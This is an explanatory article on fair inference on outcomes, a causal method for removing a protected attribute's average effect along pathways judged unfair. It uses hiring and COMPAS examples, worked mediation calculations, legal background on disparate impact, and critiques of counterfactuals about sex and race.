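# Fair inference on outcomes: removing the average effect of a protected attribute along unfair pathways

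## Protected attributes, causal graphs and counterfactual outcomes

Fair inference on outcomes (FIO) is a method for fitting a predictive model while keeping the average effect of a protected attribute on the outcome at or near zero along causal pathways that people judge unfair. A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that should not improperly influence decisions. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) proposed FIO in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* for tasks such as predicting hiring decisions or reoffending.

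In hiring, a protected attribute can affect an outcome through several pathways. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Suppose a construction firm scores applicants with such a screener. An applicant's sex may affect the score directly, if the model takes sex as an input. It may also affect the score through a strength test, on which men do better on average, or through the applicant's number of children, if sex influences that number and the model uses it.

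Most people judge these routes differently. In a very similar example, Nabi and Shpitser hold that neither sex itself nor the number of children should influence the decision, since women's careers should not suffer because of the biological necessity of bearing children. Requiring strength is reasonable for a construction job but not for an accounting job, where the route through the strength test could also be discriminatory. Someone who knows the job has to make that judgement, because no dataset can settle it.

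A cruder remedy would be to make the firm reject men and women at the same rate. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* that this also removes the part of the difference that comes from strength, so the firm might turn down a man to accept a much weaker woman, and the model becomes much less accurate.

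### Causal graphs and potential outcomes

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Let $A$ stand for sex, with 1 for men and 0 for women, and let $Y$ be the score. Leaving the number of children aside for now, let $M$ be strength. The graph contains the arrow $A \to Y$ and the route $A \to M \to Y$. Strength is a mediator because sex influences it and it influences the score. Features that sex does not influence, such as age, are called baseline features and written $C$. Arrows may run from them to both $M$ and $Y$.

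The missing arrows are important because leaving one out means assuming that neither variable directly influences the other. Chikahara and colleagues, like many others in this field, assume that domain experts supply the graph or that an algorithm infers it from data.

The potential outcome $Y(a)$ is the value $Y$ would take if an intervention set $A$ to $a$. Every applicant has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, the scores she would receive as a man and as a woman. For a woman, we assume $Y(0)$ is the score she received (an assumption called consistency), and we never observe her $Y(1)$. Population averages are easier to estimate than individual values. The average total effect of sex on the score is $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the population average.

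Strength also has potential values, $M(1)$ and $M(0)$, which let us define the nested counterfactual $Y(a, M(a'))$. This is the value $Y$ would take if $A$ were $a$ while $M$ had the value it would have had if $A$ were $a'$. For a woman, $Y(1, M(0))$ is the score she would get if the model treated her as a man and her strength stayed as it is.

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1996), a much-cited employment discrimination case, the court described almost the same quantity in words. It said the central question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex and so on, "and everything else had been the same". For a woman, Nabi and Shpitser translate the different sex as $A = 1$ and "everything else" as the job characteristics she has under $A = 0$.

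This quantity takes the attribute from one hypothetical world and the mediator from another, and *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) stresses that no real-world experiment could observe such a "cross-world" combination. Nabi and Shpitser offer an intuition for cases where the cause splits into two parts, one acting only on the mediator and the other only on the outcome. In their example of smoking, smoke causes lung cancer, the mediator, while nicotine does not, though it may affect health in other ways. A non-smoker wearing a nicotine patch gets a smoker's nicotine without the smoke, so their health corresponds to $Y(1, M(0))$. Experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names rely on a similar separation, because the name changes the race an employer perceives while the qualifications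 stay the same.

### Splitting the total effect

With the nested counterfactual in hand, the average total effect splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))]}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

The proof takes one line because the middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The natural direct effect, or direct effect for short, is the average change in the score when sex switches from female to male and strength stays at its female value. The indirect effect is the average change in the score when sex is set to male for everyone and strength switches from its female value to its male value.

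Suppose the average score would be 50 if all applicants were women and 62 if all were men. Suppose also that it would be 54 if the model treated all applicants as men but each had the strength he or she would have as a woman. The total effect is then 12 points, of which 4 are direct and 8 run through strength. If strength is a legitimate requirement, only the 4 direct points count as discrimination.

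The total effect can also be split by holding strength at its male value while switching sex. This gives a direct effect of $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(1))]$ and an indirect effect of $\mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$. If the average of $Y(0, M(1))$ in the invented example were 55, the direct effect would be 7 points and the indirect effect 5. The two splits differ when sex and strength interact, for instance when the model gives strength more weight for men than for women. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) attributes the difference to which of the two effects includes this interaction. The direct and indirect effects must come from the same split to add up to the total. Adding the direct effect of 4 from the first split to the indirect effect of 5 from the second gives 9 rather than 12, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns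 against this mismatch. Nabi and Shpitser use the version that holds the mediator at its baseline value, $M(0)$ in this example.

Analysts had long measured direct effects by holding the mediator constant. That does not work for indirect effects, because there is no variable one could hold constant to remove the direct arrow. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, dating from 2001) solved this problem by defining the effect along a chosen set of paths without fixing the variables on the others, in both linear and nonlinear models. The same method handles the construction firm's full problem. One switches sex to male for the direct arrow and for the number of children, keeps it female for strength, and compares the resulting score with the score under $A = 0$. FIO's formal criterion is based on the average difference between these two scores.

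### Why group rates can mislead

Many fairness criteria don't use causal graphs or counterfactuals and instead compare the groups' observed rates. The best known in American employment practice is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 74%, which is below the 80% threshold. Computer scientists have since turned the rule into a target for algorithms. Another popular criterion, equalized odds, requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be the same across groups. In hiring, this would mean that the model accepts the same share of men as of women among applicants who would do the job well, and the same share of each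 among applicants who would not.

Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule was only ever a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, and that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact (unjustified harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral). The rule also ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio as one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man at the smaller firm would reverse the finding.

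The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and that plaintiffs in disparate-impact cases must show that the specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines containing the rule from its own regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding the guidelines' interpretive portions.

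Nabi and Shpitser raise a different objection, which does not depend on the law. Both criteria are associative, meaning that they depend only on how often attributes and outcomes occur together, and two quite different causal processes can produce the same frequencies.

Overall rates can favour one group while the direct effect favours the other. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants for graduate study and 35% of its female applicants, a ratio just under four-fifths. Women had generally applied to departments that admitted fewer people. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts that an analysis accounting for choice of department found a small direct effect in favour of women. This clears the university only if the pathway through department choice is fair, which is again a judgement.

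The reverse can also happen, with similar rates hiding a large effect, and Nabi and Shpitser construct a hypothetical case to show it. Certain US states prohibit discrimination on the basis of past convictions, so let the protected attribute $A$ now be a prior conviction (1 for yes, 0 for no), let $C$ be sex and let $Y$ be 1 if the employer hires the applicant. Sex influences both the chance of a conviction and the chance of being hired, and nothing else matters for either. Half the applicants are men. Of the men, 99% have a conviction, and of the women, 1%. (Nabi and Shpitser describe the group as mostly people with convictions, but their own figures make it exactly half.) For 20,000 applicants, their probabilities give these expected counts:

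| Applicants | Number | Chance of being hired | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a conviction | 9,900 | 0.06 | 594 |
| Women with a conviction | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Men without a conviction | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Women without a conviction | 9,900 | 0.05 | 495 |

A conviction cuts a man's chance of being hired by the employer from 20% to 6% and a woman's from 5% to 1%. The overall hiring rates don't show this, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and this employer strongly prefers men. The employer hires 595 of the 10,000 people with a conviction (5.95%) and 515 of the 10,000 without one (5.15%), so if anything a conviction seems to help. The lower rate is 87% of the higher, so the case passes the four-fifths rule.

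Nabi and Shpitser propose a different test: would the hiring rates be equal if an experimenter assigned convictions at random? Under random assignment, both the people with convictions and the people without would be half men and half women. The adjustment formula gives the rates for that imagined trial:

$$p(Y(a)) = \sum_c p(Y \mid a, c)\, p(c)$$

It follows in three steps. The probability of $Y(a)$ in the whole population is its probability within each sex, averaged over the sexes. Within each sex, by an assumption called conditional ignorability, having a conviction is unrelated to the potential outcomes, so one can look only at the people whose conviction status really is $a$. For those people $Y(a)$ is the outcome they actually had, by consistency. Ignorability holds in this example because Nabi and Shpitser stipulate that no other feature matters. With their numbers:

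$$p(Y(1) = 1) = 0.5 \times 0.06 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.035$$

$$p(Y(0) = 1) = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$$

People without a conviction would be more than three times as likely to get the job. The observed rates come from the same four hiring probabilities with different weights, $p(c \mid a)$ in place of $p(c)$:

$$p(Y = 1 \mid A = 1) = 0.99 \times 0.06 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

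$$p(Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = 0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0515$$

The example is invented, and the size of the discrepancy depends on its extreme conviction rates, as Nabi and Shpitser acknowledge. If 60% of men and 40% of women had convictions and the hiring probabilities stayed the same, the observed rates would be 0.04 and 0.11, close to the causal ones, and the employer would fail the four-fifths rule. The example also doesn't record who would have done the job well, so it can be used to test selection rates but not equalized odds, although the general point about association applies to both.

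Comparing men with men and women with women fixes the problem here because sex is the only common cause of convictions and hiring, and the data include it. Nabi and Shpitser say that in general some relevant features are impossible to measure, and that causal quantities can be more complicated functions of the data than a comparison within groups. Unmeasured common causes are also a problem for causal methods, because without further assumptions they can make the effect impossible to compute from the data.

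## The fairness criterion: a zero average effect along unfair pathways

FIO condenses the comparison between two counterfactual scores into one number for the whole population. Let $\pi$ be the set of pathways from $A$ to $Y$ that someone has judged unfair, and let $Y(1,0;\pi)$ be the value $Y$ would take if $A$ were 1 along the pathways in $\pi$ and 0 along every other pathway. The mean path-specific effect is

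$$\Delta_\pi = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\pi)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

A model meets the criterion if $\Delta_\pi$ is zero, or at least lies within bounds the analyst sets in advance. If the direct arrow is the only unfair pathway, $Y(1,0;\pi)$ is $Y(1, M(0))$ and $\Delta_\pi$ is the direct effect.

With several mediators, it is harder to tell which value each variable should take. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) gives a general rule that works backwards from $Y$. A variable with an arrow into $Y$ enters with its switched value if that arrow lies on an unfair pathway, and with its value under $A = 0$ otherwise. The same rule determines each switched value from the variables that influence it, and so on back to $A$, which is 1 at the start of an unfair pathway and 0 elsewhere. Baseline features such as age stay as they are.

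When $Y$ is binary, say 1 for an applicant whom the firm hires and 0 for one it rejects, an average is the same thing as a probability:

$$\Delta_\pi = P(Y(1,0;\pi) = 1) - P(Y(0) = 1)$$

As Chikahara and colleagues stress, these are two separate marginal probabilities. Each is the share of the population that the firm would hire in one hypothetical situation, so it doesn't matter that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. But when only these shares are compared, gains for some people can cancel losses for others.

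### Two mediators in one job

For the construction firm's full problem, write $D$ for the number of children. With the direct arrow and the route through children unfair and the route through strength fair, the rule gives

$$\Delta_\pi = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, D(1), M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

Nabi and Shpitser add an arrow from the number of children to strength, creating the route $A \to D \to M \to Y$. Pregnancy might, for instance, affect an applicant's fitness. They count this route as unfair too, so $M(0)$ becomes $M(0, D(1))$, the strength an applicant would have as a woman with the number of children they would have had as a man.

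Some invented numbers show how the routes add up. Suppose the model gives men 4 extra points, takes off 2 points per child and adds half a point for each point on the strength test. Suppose also that being a man rather than a woman lowers the number of children by 0.5 on average and raises the test result by 16 points, and that each child lowers the test result by 1 point. In an additive model like this, one multiplies the numbers along each route:

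| Route | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → score | 4 | 4 |
| Sex → children → score | (−0.5) × (−2) | 1 |
| Sex → children → strength → score | (−0.5) × (−1) × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sex → strength → score | 16 × 0.5 | 8 |

The total effect is 13.25 points, and on Nabi and Shpitser's view 5.25 of them are unfair. One could also argue that a construction firm can fairly respond to a loss of strength whatever its cause, which would leave 5 unfair points. That position is reasonable, but outside simple additive models the unfair effect then depends on both $D(1)$ and $D(0)$ for the same person, which the data cannot supply (the "recanting witness" problem).

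The formula that Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 paper gives for the effect to remove for this job needs checking before anyone implements it. It switches sex only along $A \to M \to Y$, the route they consider fair. Subtracting the average of $Y(1)$ from its first term, instead of the average of $Y(0)$, gives the unfair effect, with men as the baseline group.

### A hiring example with numbers

A smaller example is enough for most of what follows. It again leaves out the number of children, and the strength test has two results, pass and fail. The score is now the probability that the firm hires the applicant.

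| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pass the test | 40% | 70% |
| Score after failing | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score after passing | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Assume that no other feature matters. Each counterfactual average then combines one sex's scores with one sex's test results:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0)] = 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.52$$

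$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.61$$

The direct effect is $0.52 - 0.36 = 0.16$, the effect through the test is $0.61 - 0.52 = 0.09$, and the total effect is 0.25. If strength is a legitimate requirement, FIO would reduce the direct effect to zero and not constrain the effect through the test.

Some software reports a different figure for the effect through the test. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present a tool that computes the effect through a mediator while holding the protected attribute at its baseline value. Here that would be $0.48 - 0.36 = 0.12$, where 0.48 is the average of $Y(0, M(1))$. This figure comes from the other way of splitting the total effect, so adding it to 0.16 does not give the total. They recover the correct total by subtracting the effect of the reverse change,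 in which sex stays male and the test results go from the male to the female pattern. That effect is −0.09, so the total is $0.16 - (-0.09) = 0.25$.

### Which group is the baseline

Nothing in the mathematics makes women the baseline group. With men as the baseline, the direct effect is the average change when the model treats everyone as a woman and test results keep their male pattern:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] = 0.48 - 0.61 = -0.13$$

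The size of the effect is 0.13 rather than 0.16. Being a man raises the average outcome by 0.2 for applicants who fail the test and by 0.1 for those who pass. Women fail more often, so averaging over their test results gives more weight to the 0.2 than averaging over men's does.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model meets the criterion, even though the gap in the previous example was only 0.03. Keep the same pass rates and suppose that women score 0.2 after failing and 0.8 after passing, while men score 0.4 and 0.5. Being a man then adds 0.2 for those who fail and subtracts 0.3 for those who pass. With women as the baseline, the direct effect is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0$, so the model meets the criterion. With men as the baseline, switching everyone to female raises the average score by 0.15. Chikahara and colleagues mention the alternative baseline in a footnote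 but use $A = 0$, as Nabi and Shpitser do. Taking women as the baseline seems natural when the concern is what women lose by being women, but a cautious firm could impose both constraints.

An analyst also has to choose which people to average over. FIO averages over the whole population. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* presents a criterion of that type for total effects, along with one that averages only over the members of a group. The second criterion compares women's acceptance rate with the rate they would face as men. In the hiring example, the two averages agree because the men and women don't differ in any baseline feature. They can differ when, for example, the female applicants are younger and the effect of sex on the model's decisions depends on age.

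### Tolerance and scale

Nabi and Shpitser allow for some remaining effect. They fix a lower bound $\epsilon_l$ and an upper bound $\epsilon_u$, which express how much discrimination one is willing to tolerate, and require

$$\epsilon_l \le \Delta_\pi \le \epsilon_u$$

Setting both bounds to zero removes the effect entirely, and they regard this as the case that matters most in practice.

They also measure effects as odds ratios. The odds of being hired are the probability of being hired divided by the probability of not being hired. For the direct effect, the odds ratio is

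$$\frac{P(Y(1,M(0)) = 1)\,/\,P(Y(1,M(0)) = 0)}{P(Y(0) = 1)\,/\,P(Y(0) = 0)}$$

In the hiring example, the odds ratio is $(0.52/0.48)/(0.36/0.64) \approx 1.93$, so the odds would nearly double. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, as does a difference of 0. Nabi and Shpitser define the odds ratio among people with the same baseline features, such as applicants of the same age, and say that under some extra assumptions it is the same for all values of those features.

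For the population as a whole, an effect that is exactly absent on one scale is absent on the other, so the choice of scale matters only when some effect is tolerated. Nabi and Shpitser let the odds ratio range from 0.95 to 1.05 in their experiments on real data. If the firm would hire 36% of applicants at baseline, that range allows a shift of a little over one percentage point either way. If it would hire only 2%, the same range allows about a tenth of a point. A tolerance of one percentage point on the difference scale is much looser for a firm that hires 2%, since it would let the hiring rate rise by half, to 3%. I know of no principled way to derive the right tolerance from the data. Like the choice of pathways, it is a judgement, in this case about how much unfairness is acceptable.

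The same bounds can also require an effect instead of removing one. Nabi and Shpitser suggest representing affirmative action in university admissions by choosing a set of valid pathways, perhaps through academic merit or even the direct arrow, and setting the lower bound above the no-effect value. The fitted model must then give the protected attribute a positive effect along those pathways.

### The recorded outcome and the model's output

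So far $Y$ has meant both the firm's hiring decision and the model's score, but the direct effect on the score can differ from the direct effect on the recorded decision. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect on the outcome in the data, such as a past hiring decision or a reoffence. Chikahara and colleagues define it as an effect on the classifier's prediction, and Nabi and Benkeser likewise constrain the prediction function.

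The target matters because a model that doesn't use the protected attribute can have a zero direct effect even when the data it was fitted to does not. Suppose the scores in the hiring example are the firm's past hiring rates, half the applicants are women, and the firm fits a new model that uses only the test result. Two thirds of the applicants who fail the test are women, and the average hiring rate for everyone who fails is about 0.27. Seven in eleven of those who pass are men, and the average hiring rate for everyone who passes is about 0.66. The new model gives every applicant one of these two averages as a score. Its direct effect is zero for each applicant, not just on average, because changing an applicant's sex while holding the test result fixed doesn't change the model's input. The direct effect in the firm's records is still 0.16.

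Dropping sex from the model also changes how much passing the test adds to a score, from 0.4 for women and 0.3 for men to 0.40 for everyone. People who pass are more often men, so the 0.40 includes part of the advantage that the firm used to give men for being men. The effect of sex through the test rises from 0.09 to about 0.12. All of this effect counts as legitimate if the test is a fair requirement.

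Nabi and Shpitser's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, depends on the same distinction. The company behind COMPAS keeps its model secret but does not use race as an input. Nabi and Shpitser therefore approximated its scores with a model based on prior convictions, age and gender. They then constructed a joint distribution, constrained only to agree with this model once race is averaged out, and estimated the direct effect of race in it. They found an odds ratio of 2.1 and concluded that the company's model is probably "severely discriminatory". But race has no direct effect on the output of a model that never receives it. The 2.1 describes outcomes in the distribution they constructed, so their conclusion follows only if the fairness criterion should apply to outcomes rather than to the model's output.

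Whether the criterion should apply to the outcome $Y$ or to the model's output seems to depend on what the data record. If $Y$ is a past hiring decision, a direct effect of sex on $Y$ is evidence about how an employer behaved. If $Y$ is recorded reoffending, which is not a decision by a court or a company, a direct effect of race on $Y$ might come from policing or from causes missing from the graph. The developer always controls the model's output.

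Even for the output, dropping the attribute is enough only when the direct arrow is the only unfair pathway. If the route through the number of children is also unfair, a model without sex as an input can still give a woman different scores with $D(0)$ and $D(1)$ children. One could also drop the number of children, but Chikahara and colleagues warn that this can discard useful information. In their example, sex barely affects the number of children, which mostly reflects unobserved features that matter for the job, such as communication skills. Removing it would then make predictions much worse and barely improve fairness.

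### Who chooses the pathways

Nabi and Shpitser take human intuition as the gold standard for judging a fairness criterion, so much depends on the choices of whoever draws the causal graph. Berarducci and colleagues, for example, analysed the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records used to predict income, in two ways. They first treated working hours as a mediator and education as a baseline feature, and found that being female directly raised the probability of a low income by about 16 percentage points. They then used household relationship and native country as baseline features, with hours and occupation as mediators, and the direct effect was about −0.5 points. They suggest that the income gap is mainly an artefact of household relationship. This assumes that sex does not influence household relationship. Nabi and Shpitser make the opposite assumption about marital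 status, a closely related feature, which they treat as a mediator on an unfair pathway.

The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* offers some legal guidance, though Nabi and Shpitser quote it slightly wrongly. The opinion, in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, has "and everything else had remained the same". A later ruling on FindLaw shows that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided the case, still uses this wording. Taken literally, the test covers only the direct arrow, because the number of children is part of "everything else". A firm that rejected all applicants with children, men and women alike, would pass the test, so treating that route as unfair goes beyond *Carson*.

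The opinion also does not fit easily with FIO's use of an average, because FIO applies the court's counterfactual to the population, while the court was concerned with individuals. Carson, a white woman, claimed that Bethlehem Steel had fired her because of her race, and the lower court had counted it against her that her replacement was also white. She lost her appeal on other grounds, but the appeals court rejected that reasoning because discrimination laws "protect persons, not classes". It gave the example of an employer that keeps Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff but keeps white workers in the top half. Such an employer cannot make up for dismissing a Black worker by later hiring another.

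The résumé experiments come closer to isolating the direct arrow. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But a name may signal social class as well as race, so the experiment does not show exactly what the employers were reacting to.

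American law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate impact to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which made the employer's intent irrelevant. Very roughly, disparate treatment corresponds to the direct arrow and disparate impact to paths through features that the job does not require. However, disparate treatment usually requires intent, and a direct effect may only reflect an unmeasured mediator. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* calls features with no legal justification in a decision "redlining attributes" and defines indirect discrimination as the effect along all causal paths through them.

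Official views about whether a pathway is acceptable can change without any new data. One example is the pathway from race through criminal convictions to hiring. In 2012 the EEOC issued guidance on how employers should screen applicants with a criminal history, and in October 2026 it voted to withdraw that guidance (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Nabi and Shpitser assume in their COMPAS analysis that using prior convictions is fair, but they say they do so for illustration.

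The withdrawal is part of a wider change in federal policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The EEOC, the Justice Department and the Department of Energy rescinded guidance that year, and the Education Department dropped the standard in July 2026, immediately and without public comment, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported. The transport and health departments and the Federal Trade Commission have also abandoned it. Civil rights groups have condemned the changes, and some have sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over its new lending rules. Employers still face some legal risk because the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion did not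 amend Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

### Can one switch sex and hold the rest fixed?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, reject the counterfactual itself. They challenge modularity, the assumption that one can change one part of a causal graph while the other parts keep working as before. Drawing an arrow from sex to the number of children, or to strength, presupposes that sex is a trait that exists on its own and causes these other things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. Expectations about who will look after children, for example, arguably belong to what it means to be a woman in a given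 society. If so, removing those expectations changes the category itself, and "a man with everything else the same" has no clear meaning. They want analysts to model what makes up the category and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of social categories. They argue that race and gender often cannot be manipulated in the way required for such counterfactuals to be true or false, so results based on those counterfactuals can mislead people in high-stakes settings.

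One reply, from Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the decision-maker's perception of race or sex, which an experimenter can alter, as in the résumé studies. Critics can answer that a name affects employers only through everything they associate with race, so the experiment hasn't isolated race from its social meaning. That seems right, but it is hardly a defect if the aim is to learn whether employers treat people worse on that basis. A more serious limit is that the applicant's education and work history are already fixed when an employer reads the name, so this reply covers the direct pathway but leaves out unfair pathways through earlier events.

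The direct arrow is even easier to interpret when the outcome is a model's output. Anyone with access to the model can change the entry for sex in the data and run it again, and the result is well defined regardless of how one answers the question of what sex is. The objection is stronger when $\pi$ includes the number of children, because $D(1)$ is the number of children a particular woman would have had as a man, and it is hard to say what her life as a man would have been like.

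The number can also be interpreted without imagining what anyone's life would have been like as the other sex. In the hiring example, 0.52 is then the average score when the model receives "male" for every applicant and a test result drawn at random from the women's results. Epidemiologists call comparisons of this kind interventional effects. Under the assumptions that make FIO's effects computable, both interpretations lead to the same formula. This also holds for the number of children if it is drawn from men with the same baseline features. The interventional version measures how a model responds to different combinations of inputs, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could still ask why a zero effect of this kind should count as the absence of discrimination.

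## Computing the average effect from data

No dataset records $Y(1, M(0))$ for anyone, so FIO can constrain the mean path-specific effect only if the effect is identified. An effect is identified if we can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given some causal assumptions. Five assumptions are enough to identify the direct effect with one mediator.

### The assumptions

The analyst needs a correct causal graph. Including an unnecessary arrow usually does little harm, because the data can show that its effect is close to zero, but omitting a real one introduces an error into every later step. Consistency then links the counterfactuals to the observed data. If $A = a$, then $M(a) = M$ and $Y(a) = Y$. If $M = m$ as well, then $Y(a, m) = Y$, where $Y(a, m)$ is the outcome under an intervention that sets $A$ to $a$ and $M$ to $m$.

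Positivity requires both sexes to occur at every value of the baseline features, so $p(a \mid c) > 0$. Any test result that occurs among women with features $c$ must also occur among men with those features, so $p(m \mid 1, c) > 0$ whenever $p(m \mid 0, c) > 0$. If some forty-year-old women fail the strength test but no forty-year-old man does, the data contain no information about how the firm treats forty-year-old men who fail.

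The assumption of no unmeasured confounding rules out hidden variables that influence two of the three variables $A$, $M$ and $Y$ among people with the same baseline features. In symbols, with $\perp$ for independence:

$$M(a) \perp A \mid C, \qquad Y(a, m) \perp (A, M) \mid C$$

Nabi and Shpitser argue that confounding of sex itself is not a concern, because sex is assigned at random at conception. This holds for the population at birth but less clearly for job applicants, because people choose whether to apply. If only unusually determined women apply to construction firms, sex and determination will be associated among the applicants even though neither causes the other.

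The last assumption concerns counterfactuals from different hypothetical worlds:

$$Y(1, m) \perp M(0) \mid C$$

Among applicants of the same age, in other words, an applicant's test result as a woman must carry no information about how the firm would treat that applicant as a man with test result $m$. With this assumption the formula for the direct effect follows in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
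\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))] &= \sum_{c,m} \mathbb{E}[Y(1,m) \mid M(0) = m, c]\; p(M(0) = m \mid c)\; p(c) \\
&= \sum_{c,m} \mathbb{E}[Y(1,m) \mid c]\; p(M(0) = m \mid c)\; p(c) \\
&= \sum_{c,m} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid 1, m, c]\; p(m \mid 0, c)\; p(c)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the population by baseline features and by the test result each person would have as a woman. The second line follows from cross-world independence. The third uses consistency and the absence of unmeasured confounding to replace counterfactuals with observed quantities, and positivity ensures that all its terms are defined. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ gives the mediation formula. In the hiring example with two test results, it combines men's scores with women's pass rates, which gives the figure of 0.52.

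Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, stress that no experiment can test or enforce cross-world independence, because nobody can observe both counterfactuals for the same person. Researchers usually justify the assumption with structural equations, here $M = g_M(A, C, \varepsilon_M)$ and $Y = g_Y(A, M, C, \varepsilon_Y)$, with noise terms $\varepsilon_M$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ that are independent of each other and of everything else. Given $C$, only $\varepsilon_Y$ makes $Y(1, m)$ vary and only $\varepsilon_M$ makes $M(0)$ vary, so the two counterfactuals are independent.

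The functions $g_M$ and $g_Y$ can have any form. Unlike some methods for individual fairness, FIO doesn't require the functions to be linear or the noise to be additive. Chikahara and colleagues consider this FIO's main advantage over those methods.

Without the cross-world assumption, the data in the hiring example give only a range for the direct effect, where $Y$ is the firm's actual decision. If all applicants were women, 60% would fail the test and 40% would pass. If all were men, the firm would hire 40% of them had they all failed and 70% had they all passed. The share of applicants who would both fail as women and be hired as men who had failed could be anything from 0% to 40%. The share who would both pass as women and be hired as men who had passed could be anything from 10% to 40%. So $\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))]$ lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and the direct effect lies between −0.26 and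 0.44, whereas with the assumption it is 0.16. Miles and colleagues take this bound for a binary mediator from earlier work by Robins and Richardson.

The problem disappears if $Y$ is the output of a model that computes a fixed score from $A$, $M$ and $C$. For given features, $Y(1, m)$ is then a constant, so it is independent of every other variable. This is another reason to distinguish the model's output from the recorded outcome. With several mediators, some of the difficulty remains, because the score $Y(1, D(1), M(0))$ depends on both the number of children an applicant would have as a man and the strength they would have as a woman, and nobody observes the two together.

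### Recanting witnesses

Some sets of pathways cannot be separated even when all the noise terms are independent. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl found the condition for this in 2005, and Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) explain it in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. The condition is the presence of a recanting witness, a variable for which an unfair pathway leads from $A$ through it to $Y$ and another route from it to $Y$ belongs to no unfair pathway. Separating the pathways would require using the variable's value under $A = 1$ for one route and its value under $A = 0$ for the other.

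In the construction firm example, the number of children is a recanting witness if the analyst considers $A \to D \to Y$ unfair but $A \to D \to M \to Y$ fair. If the direct arrow is also unfair, the counterfactual outcome is $Y(1, D(1), M(0, D(0)))$, which contains both $D(1)$ and $D(0)$.

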